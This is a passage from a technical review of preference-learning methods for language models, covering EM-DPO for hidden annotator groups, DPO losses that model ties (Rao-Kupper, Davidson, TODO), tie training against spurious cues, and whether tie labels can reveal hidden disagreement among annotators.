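EM-DPO was more accurate than plain DPO for Britain and Pakistan but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. Its accuracy, weighted by the countries' shares, was 74.2%, compared with 73.9% for plain DPO. Even training with the countries known reached only 74.8%, so any method of finding groups could gain little. Since every question offered the same options to everyone, a single model could often get the answer right for all four countries.

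EM-DPO's reward margins ranged from 0.85 for Britain to 1.62 for Pakistan, compared with 0.61 and 1.19 for plain DPO, and they exceeded those of the models trained with the countries known. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found hidden structure within the countries, but the simulation put no such structure there. A likelier explanation is that five rounds of EM trained the models for longer, since a margin grows when a model becomes more confident, even if it doesn't become more accurate.

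The experiment shows that EM-DPO can run on pairwise labels when the developer knows which labels came from the same person. It used no three-way choices, so it can't be used to judge which label format is better.

### Did merging reduce the largest regret?

Chidambaram and colleagues compared the merged model with plain DPO and with uniform sampling, which picks one of the group models at random. The table gives the largest regret of any group.

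| Method | Opinion surveys | Personality data |
|---|---|---|
| Merging by smallest worst-case regret | 1.73 | 3.44 |
| Plain DPO | 3.18 | 4.14 |
| Uniform sampling | 3.54 | 6.26 |

On the opinion surveys, merging cut the largest regret by 46% compared with plain DPO. On the personality data, it cut the largest regret by 17%, and another group's regret rose from 1.46 to 1.74. Compared with uniform sampling, merging cut the largest regret on the personality data by 45%. Chidambaram and colleagues write that merging almost halved the regrets on this data compared with both alternatives, but this is true only for uniform sampling. Uniform sampling is a weak baseline when groups disagree, because most people get a response from a model trained for someone else.

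The improvement over plain DPO may not come from protecting the worst-served group. With equal weights, every annotator counts the same and the method is plain DPO. At each round, the published algorithm makes a group's weight proportional to exp(0.01 × regret). With the final regrets on the personality data, the worst-served of the four groups would have 25.5% of the weight, barely more than an equal share. If the program instead multiplied the previous weights at each of its 20 rounds, as such methods usually do, that share could reach about 37%. The merging run also processed 160,000 labels, more than three passes through the opinion data, so longer training might explain some of the difference. A plain DPO run of the same length would test this.

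The regrets also depend on the group models being accurate. Chidambaram and colleagues calculate the regrets from the implicit rewards of EM-DPO's own models, and on the personality data they report four groups although the simulation had three types. A low regret means that the merged model produces text that gets high rewards from those four models. Those models predict the opposed types' choices correctly only 58% of the time, so the simulated people may have preferred quite different text.

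## How does DPO learn from ties, and are the resulting models better?

DPO can learn from ties if the developer replaces the Bradley-Terry model with one that gives a tie its own probability. A tie label then pulls the reward margin towards zero instead of pushing one response above the other. In published experiments, models trained this way do about as well as models trained with DPO on clear preferences alone, and better in some tests. Only one of those experiments used ties labelled by people.

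### Why developers discard ties

Plain DPO has no outcome for a tie. If a developer records one of two equal responses as the winner anyway, DPO pushes that response up and the other down. The push weakens as the margin between them grows but, as Guo and colleagues point out, it never reverses, so training on that label never brings the two responses back to equality.

Many developers have avoided the problem of ties by leaving such pairs out of training. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from that year. Meta trained Llama 3 on pairs in which the chosen response was "significantly better or better" and discarded pairs of similar responses. For Qwen2, Alibaba had a reward model pick the best and worst of several responses, which makes close pairs unlikely. The version of the paper published in 2025 at NeurIPS,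 a machine-learning conference, still describes discarding ties as common practice.

Discarding pairs wastes the money spent on labelling them. It can also waste information, an objection the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper raised in 1967 when they extended the Bradley-Terry model to allow a "no preference" answer.

### Two models of a tie

Rao and Kupper assumed that people can't perceive very small differences. Suppose a person perceives the reward gap between A and B with some random error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person picks A whenever the perceived gap favours A, however slightly. Under the Rao-Kupper model, the perceived gap must exceed a threshold α before the person states a preference, and otherwise they call a tie. With d for the true gap, r(x, A) − r(x, B), this gives

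P(A over B) = σ(d − α),

P(B over A) = σ(−d − α),

P(tie) = σ(d + α) − σ(d − α).

If α is 0, ties disappear and the Bradley-Terry model returns.

Roger Davidson took a different route in 1970. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's wins outnumber B's by a factor of e^d, and Davidson wanted to keep this rule, which the Rao-Kupper model breaks. He added the requirement that the chance of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, which is the square root of their product:

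P(tie) = 2ν × √(P(A over B) × P(B over A)).

Together the two requirements give

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν × e^(−d/2)),

where the constant ν sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues assume that two equally good responses tie half the time, which means an α of 1.10 (the logarithm of 3) and a ν of 1.

| Reward difference | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bradley-Terry | 50% | – | 50% |
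| 0 | Rao-Kupper | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 0 | Davidson | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | Bradley-Terry | 88% | – | 12% |
| 2 | Rao-Kupper | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| 2 | Davidson | 53% | 39% | 7% |

With ν at 1, the Davidson model can be pictured as a person judging the pair twice, each time as a Bradley-Terry chooser who perceives half the reward gap, and calling a tie if the two judgments conflict. At a gap of 2, each judgment favours A 73% of the time, so both do so 53% of the time. Ties also decline more slowly as the reward gap grows. At a gap of 4, 21% of comparisons still end in a tie, compared with 5% under Rao-Kupper.

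Discarding ties distorts the margin DPO learns under the Rao-Kupper model but not under the Davidson model. At a gap of 2, the untied labels split 88–12 under the Davidson model, so plain DPO would learn the correct margin of 2. Under the Rao-Kupper model they split 94–6, because the threshold removes a larger share of B's wins than of A's, and DPO would learn a margin of 2.8. A developer who filters out ties may therefore exaggerate the differences between the remaining responses.

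Even a developer who corrects for this loses precision. When the gap is 2, B wins so rarely that the ratio of wins is hard to measure, but ties are common, and their frequency indicates how large the gap is. If everyone has the same known threshold, estimating this gap from untied labels alone takes about 3.3 times as many comparisons as using all the labels under the Rao-Kupper model, and about 1.5 times as many under the Davidson model. When two responses are equally good, ties add nothing to an estimate of the gap once the threshold is known.

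### The two losses

Both models fit into DPO easily. The formula for the reward margin m comes from the objective with its penalty, not from the Bradley-Terry model, so it still holds. Both models also depend on the rewards only through their difference, so the unknown term Z(x) still cancels. One therefore replaces d with m and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded answer. Chen and colleagues call the two resulting methods DPO-RK and DPO-D. For DPO-RK, the losses are

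win loss = −log σ(m − α),

tie loss = −log σ(m − α) − log σ(−m − α) − log(e^(2α) − 1).

The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect training. The other two terms are the losses for a win by A and a win by B, so DPO-RK treats a tie as one win for each side. A's win pushes the margin m up with strength σ(α − m), and B's win pushes it down with strength σ(α + m). These pushes cancel when the margin is 0. At any other margin, the push towards 0 is larger, so the tie pulls the margin back towards 0.

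For DPO-D, the losses are

win loss = log(1 + e^(−m) + 2ν × e^(−m/2)),

tie loss = win loss + m/2 − log(2ν).

When ν is 1, a win by A pushes the margin up by σ(−m/2), and a tie pushes it by σ(−m/2) − 1/2, which is again zero at a margin of 0. The table shows the pushes for both methods. The plain DPO values for a tie apply when the developer recorded it as a win for A.

| Label | Current margin | Plain DPO | DPO-RK | DPO-D |
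|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred | 0 | +0.50 | +0.75 | +0.50 |
| A preferred | 2 | +0.12 | +0.29 | +0.27 |
| Tie | −2 | +0.88 | +0.67 | +0.23 |
| Tie | 0 | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Tie | 2 | +0.12 | −0.67 | −0.23 |

Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses, and 40 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 50 call a tie. If the developer discards the ties, DPO learns a margin of log(40 / 10), or 1.39. If the developer picks a random winner for each tie, the labels split about 65–35 and the margin is 0.62. DPO-RK learns a margin of 0.78 from the three-way split, and DPO-D learns 1.24. The last two margins depend on the assumption that equal responses tie half the time. Chen and colleagues fixed the constants that set this tie rate in advance, but a developer could tune them.

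### Translation and summarisation

Chen and colleagues first tested whether ties harm plain DPO. For translation, they used BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a multilingual model, to sample 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence in a public 2020 test set. They scored the translations with BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares each one with a reference translation. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations of a sentence became a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores became a tied pair. This produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind. A smaller French–English experiment had about 800 of each.

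For summarisation, Chen and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B and the TL;DR dataset, which contains pairs of summaries of forum posts with a recorded winner for each pair. The dataset marks no ties, so they trained a model on all the pairs with plain DPO and measured the reward margin it gave to each. They then relabelled the pair with the smallest margin for each post as tied, which produced about 14,000 tied pairs, or 15.3% of the data. This procedure labels a pair as tied for every post, even when all of the post's pairs have a clear winner.

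In all three experiments, the best plain DPO models were trained only on clear pairs. When Chen and colleagues added tied pairs, labelling the response with the slightly higher score (or the original winner) as preferred, performance fell at almost every distance from the reference model. This supports developers who filter out ties. In one Chinese–English run, the margins on clear pairs grew less than they had without the ties, and the margins on tied pairs hardly grew. The loss decreased on clear pairs but increased on tied ones.

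The ties also kept the models closer to the reference model. When both responses in a tied pair are equally likely to be labelled the winner, DPO pushes their margin towards 0, which preserves their relative probabilities under the reference model. The effect was stronger in translation, where half the pairs were ties, than in summarisation, where far fewer were.

DPO-RK and DPO-D used the same mixture of clear and tied pairs without the loss of quality. They performed about as well as plain DPO trained on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model. At any given distance from that model, they performed better. Chen and colleagues varied the penalty weight β for each method, so a stronger penalty on plain DPO would not have produced the same result. They measured translation quality with BLEURT, and summary quality by how often PairRM, a model that compares two texts, ranked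 the new summary above one written by a person.

To test what the models had learned from ties, Chen and colleagues built new clear and tied pairs from a 2018 Chinese–English test set, in the same way as before, and classified them by the trained models' reward margins. Under the Rao-Kupper rule, a pair counts as a tie if a tie is more probable than a win for either side. With their constants, this means a margin within about 0.85 of zero. The table gives the results for a β of 0.1.

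| Training | Standard deviation of margins on tied pairs | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, clear pairs | 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| Plain DPO, clear and tied pairs | 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

After training on clear pairs alone, plain DPO strongly favoured one response in most of the tied pairs. The average margin on these pairs was only 0.7, but the large standard deviation means that individual margins were often far from zero in either direction. A margin of 13 amounts to near certainty. Adding ties to plain DPO produced just over half of the 13-point gain in accuracy, and changing the loss produced the rest.

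Accuracy depended heavily on β. At a β of 1, plain DPO on clear pairs scored 50.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and DPO-RK scored 58.5%. At a β of 0.1, the Davidson rule gave similar results to the Rao-Kupper rule, with DPO-D scoring 73.8% compared with 65.3% for plain DPO on clear pairs.

Since BLEURT supplied both the training labels and the correct answers, the test measures whether a model can recognise pairs with close BLEURT scores. Readers might still prefer one translation in some of those pairs.

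### Two tasks in the conference version

Unlike the preprint, the 2025 version of the paper claims better performance than DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. In the conference slides, Chen describes how the two new experiments defined a tie.

The translation experiment used the ALMA-R-Preference dataset. Two translations counted as tied if different automatic measures ranked them in opposite orders. According to Chen, the new methods beat plain DPO on every measure when plain DPO was trained on clear pairs. The comparison used each method's best result over five values of β.

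For mathematics, the researchers used GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which solved 70.9% of the test problems before preference training. They sampled eight solutions to each training problem. If all eight were correct, they took two at random as a tie. Chen attributes the better results to "higher preservation of correctness". This is plausible. Plain DPO can't learn from a problem when every solution is right, because there is no winner, and training on the harder problems may disturb solutions that already work. A tie on the easy problem trains the model to keep the balance between two correct solutions.

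Correctness is a firmer basis for a tie than similar automatic scores, because two correct solutions are equal by the standard the test applies. People may still prefer one of them, for example because it is easier to follow.

### TODO: a lower threshold and mixed results

TODO, the method of Guo and colleagues, also uses the Rao-Kupper model, which they call the Tie-rank Oriented Bradley-Terry model. Its losses differ from DPO-RK's only in the threshold, α. Guo and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives equally good responses only a 24% chance of tying, and they report that values between 0.1 and 0.8 made little difference.

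They trained Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset scored by GPT-4. Two responses counted as tied if they had the same score, a weighted combination of ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. They varied the share of ties from 0 to 30% but kept the total at 20,000, so each tie replaced a clear pair. Chen and colleagues instead added ties to the clear pairs they already had.

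The table shows average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Before preference training, Mistral scored 69.3 and Llama 3 scored 71.1.

| Share of ties | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, TODO | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

TODO has the higher average in every comparison, but ties can't explain most of its advantage. Its largest lead by far, 4.8 points for Mistral, appears when the training data contain no ties. TODO then differs from DPO only in its threshold, which contains no information about ties and just requires the winning response to lead by more before the training push weakens. Chen and colleagues point out that a fixed threshold like this makes the loss equivalent to a version of ODPO, an earlier variant of DPO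 designed to account for how strong a preference is.

The ties themselves seem to contribute little. Raising their share from 0 to 20% improved TODO's average by 0.15 points for Mistral and lowered it slightly for Llama 3. Mistral's scores under plain DPO rose by more than 4 points when 10% of the pairs were ties, then fell by 5 points between 20% and 30%. These swings suggest that much of the variation comes from the training runs. The six tests also measure whether a model keeps its knowledge and reasoning rather than whether people prefer its answers.

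A separate comparison measured how often a Mistral model gave the higher probability of winning to the preferred response in a test pair. One of the two datasets came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots and can call a tie. The ties in this dataset are the only ones in any of the experiments that were chosen by people.

| Training data | DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|
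| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.4% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| Chatbot Arena, no ties | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 17% ties | 76.3% | 78.5% |

On UltraFeedback, ties made both methods slightly less accurate. On Chatbot Arena, they reduced DPO's accuracy by 1.1 points and raised TODO's by 1.7, to the highest of any method on that data. TODO's gain is encouraging because tie labels matter most when the annotators are people. But a single gain of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance. The UltraFeedback test set had 1,500 pairs, and accuracy on a test of that size has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

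The comparison between the methods is at least fair, because TODO isn't penalised for being able to predict ties. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if a win for the preferred response was the most probable of the three outcomes. With α at 0.5, a tie is never the most probable outcome. Even at a margin of 0, each response has a 38% chance of winning, compared with 24% for a tie. TODO is therefore correct whenever its margin has the right sign, as DPO is. For the same reason, TODO with this threshold can't be used to classify pairs as tied in the way that Chen and colleagues did.

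GPT-4 Turbo also graded the models from these experiments on MT Bench, a set of conversations. Trained on UltraFeedback without ties, DPO scored 5.94 and TODO 5.85. With 20% ties, DPO fell to 5.55 and TODO rose to 5.96. As in the work of Chen and colleagues, the clearest benefit of a tie-aware loss is preventing the damage that ties do to plain DPO. It is much less certain whether training with ties is better than training on clear pairs alone.

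### Tie training with plain DPO

Other researchers add ties to plain DPO to stop a model from relying on irrelevant cues. If better answers also tend to be longer, for example, length helps to predict the labels, and DPO may reward length itself. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that this happens even if every label is correct and the data are unlimited. The model then fails when the longer answer is worse.

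The proposed remedy is to collect pairs of equal value and give them balanced labels. The developer either picks the winner at random or includes the pair twice, once with each response as the winner. The loss stays exactly as it was. For a pair with a margin of m, the push from a random label averages

½σ(−m) − ½σ(m) = −½ tanh(m/2),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. At a margin of 2 the average push is −0.38, and at 0 it is zero. Including the pair twice produces the tie loss of DPO-RK with its threshold set to 0, apart from the constant term. Plain DPO can therefore learn from a tie without a new model of choice, provided that the labels favour neither response.

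This seems to conflict with the damage that Chen and colleagues observed, but the experiments differ in two ways. Chen and colleagues recorded each tied pair once, with a fixed winner, so the model could reduce its loss by memorising arbitrary differences between near-equal texts. They also measured quality on data similar to the training data, whereas the intended benefit of tie training appears when a cue that used to accompany good answers no longer does.

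According to *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, models rely less on irrelevant cues as the share of ties grows, and near-ties work almost as well as exact ones. Adding ties without limit would be self-defeating, since ties alone contain no information about which answers are better. The method also depends on the judgment that the two responses are equal. One exchange in the discussion below the paper concerns evaluators who can judge only how good a response looks after careful inspection. Ties from such evaluators could reduce a model's reliance on cues that mislead a hasty reader, but could not train it to do better than what looks good to a careful reader.

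### Selective Tie Learning

Many ties have little effect on training because the model already treats the two responses equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore ask which ties are worth training on. To create candidate ties, they take the preferred response from an existing pair with a clear preference and match it with a copy that differs only in cues thought to be irrelevant.

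To choose among the candidate ties, the developer trains a model with DPO on the clear pairs alone and calculates its reward margin for each tie. A large margin means that the model scores one response much higher than the other when the two should be equal. The developer keeps the ties with the largest absolute margins and trains a new model, from the same starting point as the first, on the clear pairs and the selected ties.

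The mathematical case for this rule assumes that the model's rewards are linear in its features. Moya and colleagues measure reliance on irrelevant cues as the average square of what those cues contribute to the reward differences in the training pairs. They then calculate how much a small amount of training on one tie would reduce this reliance. The effect has two factors. The first is tanh(m/2), the strength of the pull, and the second depends on whether the pull opposes the model's current reliance once the rest of the model has adjusted. If it doesn't, training on the tie can increase the reliance.

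Calculating the second factor for a language model takes a lot of computation and requires a way to measure reliance on the irrelevant cues. Moya and colleagues show that the margin, m, can replace this factor on average if the differences between tied responses follow a bell curve with the same pattern of variation as the training data. The expected benefit is then proportional to m × tanh(m/2), so a tie with a margin of 4 has about eight times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 1.

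In simulations that matched the linear theory, the formula for the effect of a single tie correctly predicted the direction of the change in 99.8% of cases. Selecting 100 ties by margin gave the same accuracy as using about 300 random ones. The advantage persisted in a small neural reward model that did not meet the theory's assumptions. With 500 ties, selecting by margin gave accuracy about 7.5 percentage points higher than selecting at random, and higher than using 1,500 random ties.

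Moya and colleagues then fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two tasks. In the first, the model recommended one of two hotels. A hotel's value depended on its price, distance and star rating, plus some fixed noise, but seven other details, such as the age of the building, were also correlated with better hotels in the training data. To make a tie, the researchers replaced those seven details in the better hotel's profile with another hotel's. The second task paired a safe response with an unsafe one, and the safe one was always preferred. The researchers inserted emojis so that safe responses usually had more of them, and made ties by removing every emoji from the safe response.

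At test time, the irrelevant cues were misleading. Better hotels had the details of worse ones, and safe responses usually had fewer emojis. The table gives the models' accuracy after training with 500 ties.

| Selection of ties | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Largest margins | 92.1% | 68.4% |
| At random | 74.6% | 59.3% |

Selecting 300 ties by margin on hotels, or 500 on emojis, was enough to exceed the accuracy achieved with 750 random ties. The more resource-intensive rule, which estimates both factors, did about as well on hotels and worse on emojis. The advantage over random selection shrinks as the developer uses more of the available ties, and disappears when they use all of them.

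These results are strong, but the conditions were artificial, because the researchers chose the irrelevant cues, planted them in the data and knew how to remove them. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties from ordinary preference data and how many to use. Some cues, such as length, are harder to isolate than an emoji, because shortening an answer may also remove something useful.

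Deciding that a cue is irrelevant is also harder when people have different tastes. Members of population A don't care about formality, but everyone in population B does. If a developer trained a model for B on tied responses that differ only in formality, the model would learn not to favour either style, even though everyone in B has a preference.

Researchers have also used ties to train separate reward models. Moya and colleagues cite RRM (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which adds "neutral" pairs to the training data to make a reward model less sensitive to irrelevant features. Moya and colleagues note that RRM keeps many of these pairs even after filtering, so training takes more compute. Guo and colleagues suggest training a reward model with TODO's losses, but leave this to future work.

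### Did any of the ties come from disagreement?

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models describe an annotator who sometimes sees no difference worth reporting. Chen and colleagues built their ties from automatic scores, from a DPO model's margins and from correct solutions, so their experiments don't test those models as descriptions of people. An automatic rule gives the same result every time, but under the Rao-Kupper model with the constants Chen and colleagues used, a person calls a tie in a quarter of comparisons even when one response's reward is higher by 2. Ties from people would therefore include many pairs of unequal quality, and some annotators would call ties more readily than others. A loss with one fixed threshold might work less well on such data.

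The Chatbot Arena experiment used ties chosen by people, who presumably differed in what they wanted. But Guo and colleagues fitted one reward function to everyone's choices and reported one overall accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether some groups gained at the expense of others.

The translation experiment with conflicting automatic measures comes closest to a test of disagreement. If one measure prefers the first translation and another prefers the second, DPO-RK and DPO-D train the model towards a margin of 0. The resulting models scored better on every measure, which suggests that this can be a sensible compromise. But the researchers knew what each measure preferred, and with hidden groups they could not tell from the labels which annotators belonged together. Some of the summaries that Chen and colleagues reclassified as tied may also have had small margins because people had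 judged similar pairs differently, but the procedure can't distinguish those from summaries that were equally good.

Finding out how these losses treat population B would require simulating groups with opposite preferences and giving them a tie option, which none of the studies did.

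## Can tie labels reveal hidden disagreement?

Tie labels can reveal hidden disagreement if the developer knows how readily people call ties. People with strong but opposite preferences seldom call a tie, while indifferent people often do, even though both populations split 50–50 when they have to choose. But indifferent people who are reluctant to call ties will also produce few of them, so the labels on a single pair can't show whether people disagree or are indifferent but reluctant to say so.

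### Populations A and B with a tie option

Suppose everyone in population A is indifferent to formality, while half of population B gives it a weight of +2 and the other half −2. Both populations compare two responses that differ by 1 unit of formality, and they label ties according to the Rao-Kupper model with a threshold of 1.10. Chen and colleagues use the same threshold, but they don't apply the model to hidden groups.

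In A, everyone's reward gap is 0, so half the comparisons end in a tie and each response wins a quarter of them. In B, everyone has a reward gap of 2, but half the people favour one response and half favour the other. Each person picks their favourite 71% of the time, calls a tie 25% of the time and picks the other response 4% of the time. Across both halves, each response wins 38% of comparisons and 25% are ties.

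| Weights on formality | Threshold | More formal response wins | Tie | Less formal response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 (population A) | 1.10 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Half +2, half −2 (population B) | 1.10 | 38% | 25% | 38% |
| 40% +2, 60% 0 | 1.10 | 43% | 40% | 17% |
| 70% +2, 30% −2 | 1.10 | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| All 0 | 0.50 | 38% | 25% | 38% |

The third and fourth rows show the other two populations that pairwise labels can't distinguish. The tie option separates them too, because 60% of people are indifferent in one and none are indifferent in the other.

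This works because the chance of a tie depends on the size of a person's reward gap and not on its direction. Opposite preferences cancel out in the wins, but both reduce the number of ties. With a single feature, let d again be the difference between the two responses and θ a person's weight. For a threshold of 1.10, averaging over the population gives

P(tie) = 1/2 − (3d²/32) × avg(θ²) + (5d⁴/512) × avg(θ⁴) − …

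These are the even moments, which are missing from pairwise labels. The difference between the two responses' win shares gives the odd moments. No moment drops out of either series, for the same reason as with three-way choices: the coefficients depend on the derivatives of the logistic curve at odds of 3 instead of 1. In the linear model with bounded weights, anonymous tie labels would therefore identify the whole distribution of weights if everyone has this threshold on every question.

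Tie labels would also reveal hidden disagreement with few labels. About 16 from population B would put the share of ties two standard errors below 50%. The corresponding test with three-way choices took about 20 labels, and each annotator had to read three responses instead of two. But the three-way test has a firmer benchmark, because people who are indifferent between three clearly different responses in a shuffled order will choose each a third of the time. The 50% benchmark for ties is an assumption about how people use the tie option.

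### A different threshold looks like disagreement

The last row of the table shows what happens if that assumption is wrong. Everyone is indifferent, as in population A, but with a threshold of 0.50 they call ties less readily. Under the Rao-Kupper model, the odds that two equally good responses tie are (e^α − 1) / 2 to 1, where α is the threshold. When α is 1.10, e^α is 3 and the odds are even. When α is 0.50, e^α is about 1.65 and the odds are about 1 to 3, so 25% of comparisons end in a tie and the result is the same as for population B.

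Both thresholds come from published work, as Guo and colleagues use 0.50 for TODO. If 25% of answers were ties and the rest were evenly split, a developer using Chen and colleagues' threshold would conclude that the population was deeply divided, while one using TODO's would conclude that nobody cared. Neither group estimated its threshold from people's answers.

Labels on several pairs can distinguish indifference from hidden disagreement if the threshold for calling a tie is the same for every pair. The indifferent population with the lower threshold calls ties 25% of the time, however much the responses differ in formality. In population B, the tie rate is close to 50% for nearly identical responses and falls to 42% at a difference of half a unit, 25% at 1 unit and 5% at 2 units. But people may also call fewer ties when two responses look more different, even if they like both equally.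 If the threshold can vary in this way, an indifferent population can produce the same tie rates as B at every difference in formality.

Differences in people's thresholds for calling a tie can completely hide disagreement. Suppose that half of population B always calls a tie when allowed to and the other half never does, regardless of which style each person prefers. Then half the comparisons end in a tie, whatever the difference in formality, and each response wins a quarter. Population A gives exactly the same results with a threshold of 1.10, so the tie labels don't reveal the division in B.

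Even with a correct threshold, a model of the wrong form can underestimate the disagreement. Under the Davidson model with the constant that Chen and colleagues chose, equally good responses also tie half the time, but population B calls ties in 39% of comparisons at 1 unit. A developer who fitted the Rao-Kupper model to that figure would still detect the disagreement, but would put the weights at about ±1.1 instead of ±2, little more than half their true size.

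### Measuring the threshold with identical products

Researchers who test consumer products make a similar argument. Brockhoff notes in *Paired preference data with a no preference option* that a sizeable proportion of people still report a preference when they compare two identical samples. In 2012, D. M. Ennis and J. M. Ennis proposed measuring that proportion for each product category and called it the "identicality norm". They argued that such norms can point to segments of consumers with different tastes, even if each person makes only one comparison.

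In population B with a threshold of 1.10, people would state a preference between identical responses half the time, so the norm would be 50%. For the actual pair, 75% state a preference, and these preferences split evenly between the two responses. An indifferent population with the lower threshold would state a preference 75% of the time even for identical responses, so its result for the actual pair would match the norm. The norm has to come from a very large sample, because otherwise the test that Ennis and Ennis suggested too often reports a difference from the norm when there is none.

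The method would be awkward to apply to chatbot responses. Two identical samples of a drink can pass for different products, but a reader will notice that two texts are the same and may call a tie for that reason alone. A developer could use close paraphrases, but would then have to assume that nobody prefers either wording. Brockhoff reports that the norm can also depend on the kind of product, so a norm for recipes might not apply to legal advice. A single average norm also can't reveal the mixture of people who always call ties and people who never do, because that mixture has the same norm as a population in which everyone has a threshold of 1.10.

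According to *Modeling heterogeneity in ranked responses by nonparametric maximum likelihood* (2011), Matthews and Morris modelled ties and differences between people together in 1995 by extending an earlier model of paired comparisons. They used a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how a set of shares, such as the chances of a win, a tie and a loss, varies from person to person. If each person gives only one label, a Dirichlet model predicts only the average shares, so the labels cannot be used to estimate how much people vary. The inference about population B needs the additional assumption that links ties to the size of the reward gap.

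### What one comparison can reveal without a threshold

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, drop that assumption, along with rewards and the Bradley-Terry model. They consider one pair of responses, A and B, at a time. In their model, every annotator has a stable hidden type, and each type has its own chances of preferring A, preferring B or giving a "non-binary" answer. Non-binary answers include ties, abstentions, refusals and judgements that the responses can't be compared.

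Three quantities then describe a population's view of a pair. The average direction, μ, is the share of people who would answer A minus the share who would answer B. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of that difference between types. It is 0 if all types lean the same way to the same degree, and 1 if half the people always prefer A and the other half always prefer B. The share of non-binary answers is n. (Saravanan and colleagues write it as α, the symbol used here for the threshold.)

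If the interface forces a choice, they assume that a person with a non-binary answer tosses a fair coin. Response A then gets a share of (1 + μ) / 2 of the pairwise labels. Unlimited anonymous labels therefore identify μ, but they leave every combination of τ and n that satisfies

n ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − n − μ².

The limits exist because a type that often gives non-binary answers can't lean strongly towards A or B. If a type gives such an answer 30% of the time, its lean, the difference between its chances of choosing A and B, can't exceed 0.7 in size. Averaging this limit over the types gives the bound on n. The square of a number between −1 and 1 is never larger than its absolute value, so the average squared lean can't exceed 1 − n either. Subtracting μ² gives the bound on τ.

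Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within these limits is possible. A population with a single type has a τ of 0. If each person always repeats their own answer, whether A, B or neither, τ reaches its upper limit. Mixing these two kinds of population produces every value in between.

Suppose A wins 70% of pairwise comparisons, so μ is 0.4. No analysis of the pairwise labels can rule out any of three explanations. Everyone may lean towards A and choose it 70% of the time, which makes both τ and n zero. Or 70% of people may always choose A and 30% always choose B, which makes τ 0.84. Or 40% may always choose A while the other 60% have no preference and choose at random, which makes n 0.6 and τ 0.24.

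### Three worlds behind a 50–50 split

When the labels split evenly, the limits allow any n from 0 to 1 and any τ up to 1 − n. Saravanan and colleagues pick out the three extreme cases.

| World | How people judge the pair | τ | n | Pairwise labels (A–B) | Labels with a tie option (A–tie–B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Everyone picks at random each time | 0 | 0 | 50–50 | 50–0–50 |
| Split | Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 1 | 0 | 50–50 | 50–0–50 |
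| No preference | Everyone would answer "neither" | 0 | 1 | 50–50 | 0–100–0 |

A developer might want to respond differently to each world. Saravanan and colleagues suggest averaging out the disagreement in the noisy world, personalising the model in the split world, and asking for more information or abstaining in the world with no preference. But a developer can't use pairwise labels to choose among these responses, because any test that uses them to decide between two of the worlds will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two.

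A tie option identifies the world with no preference, but the noisy and split worlds still can't be told apart. This is an instance of a general theorem that anonymous tie labels identify μ and n but leave τ anywhere between 0 and 1 − n − μ². The developer needs repeated labels from the same person to identify τ in this framework.

Tie labels therefore give an upper bound on persistent disagreement but don't measure it. If 90% of people call a tie and the rest split evenly, τ can't exceed 0.1. If only 25% call a tie, as in population B, the bound is 0.75. The true value is 0.45 for B but 0 for the indifferent population with the lower threshold, which has the same bound. A high share of ties is evidence against deep disagreement whatever people's thresholds are. Treating a low share as evidence for deep disagreement requires a further assumption, such as the Rao-Kupper model.

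The theorem's result is so negative partly because it allows people's answers to one question to be unrelated to their answers to any other, whereas the linear model connects all pairs through the same weights. Saravanan and colleagues also allow the chance of a non-binary answer to be unrelated to the strength of a person's preference, whereas the Rao-Kupper model derives both from the reward gap. The positive and negative results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions, and a developer has to decide which assumptions fit the annotators.

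Even when the third quantity is known, its meaning may be unclear. A single "neither" button gives only the total share of non-binary answers. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would identify the share of each, but leave τ unknown. Persistent disagreement is also a purely statistical quantity, so it could come from differences in annotators' values or in how they interpreted the instructions.

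### When undecided people don't toss a fair coin

The fair coin is an optimistic assumption, as Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose nobody has a preference between two responses, but people who must choose pick the longer one 60% of the time. The labels split 60–40, just as they would if the average direction were really 0.2. If we don't know the size of this bias, we can't identify even μ from pairwise labels.

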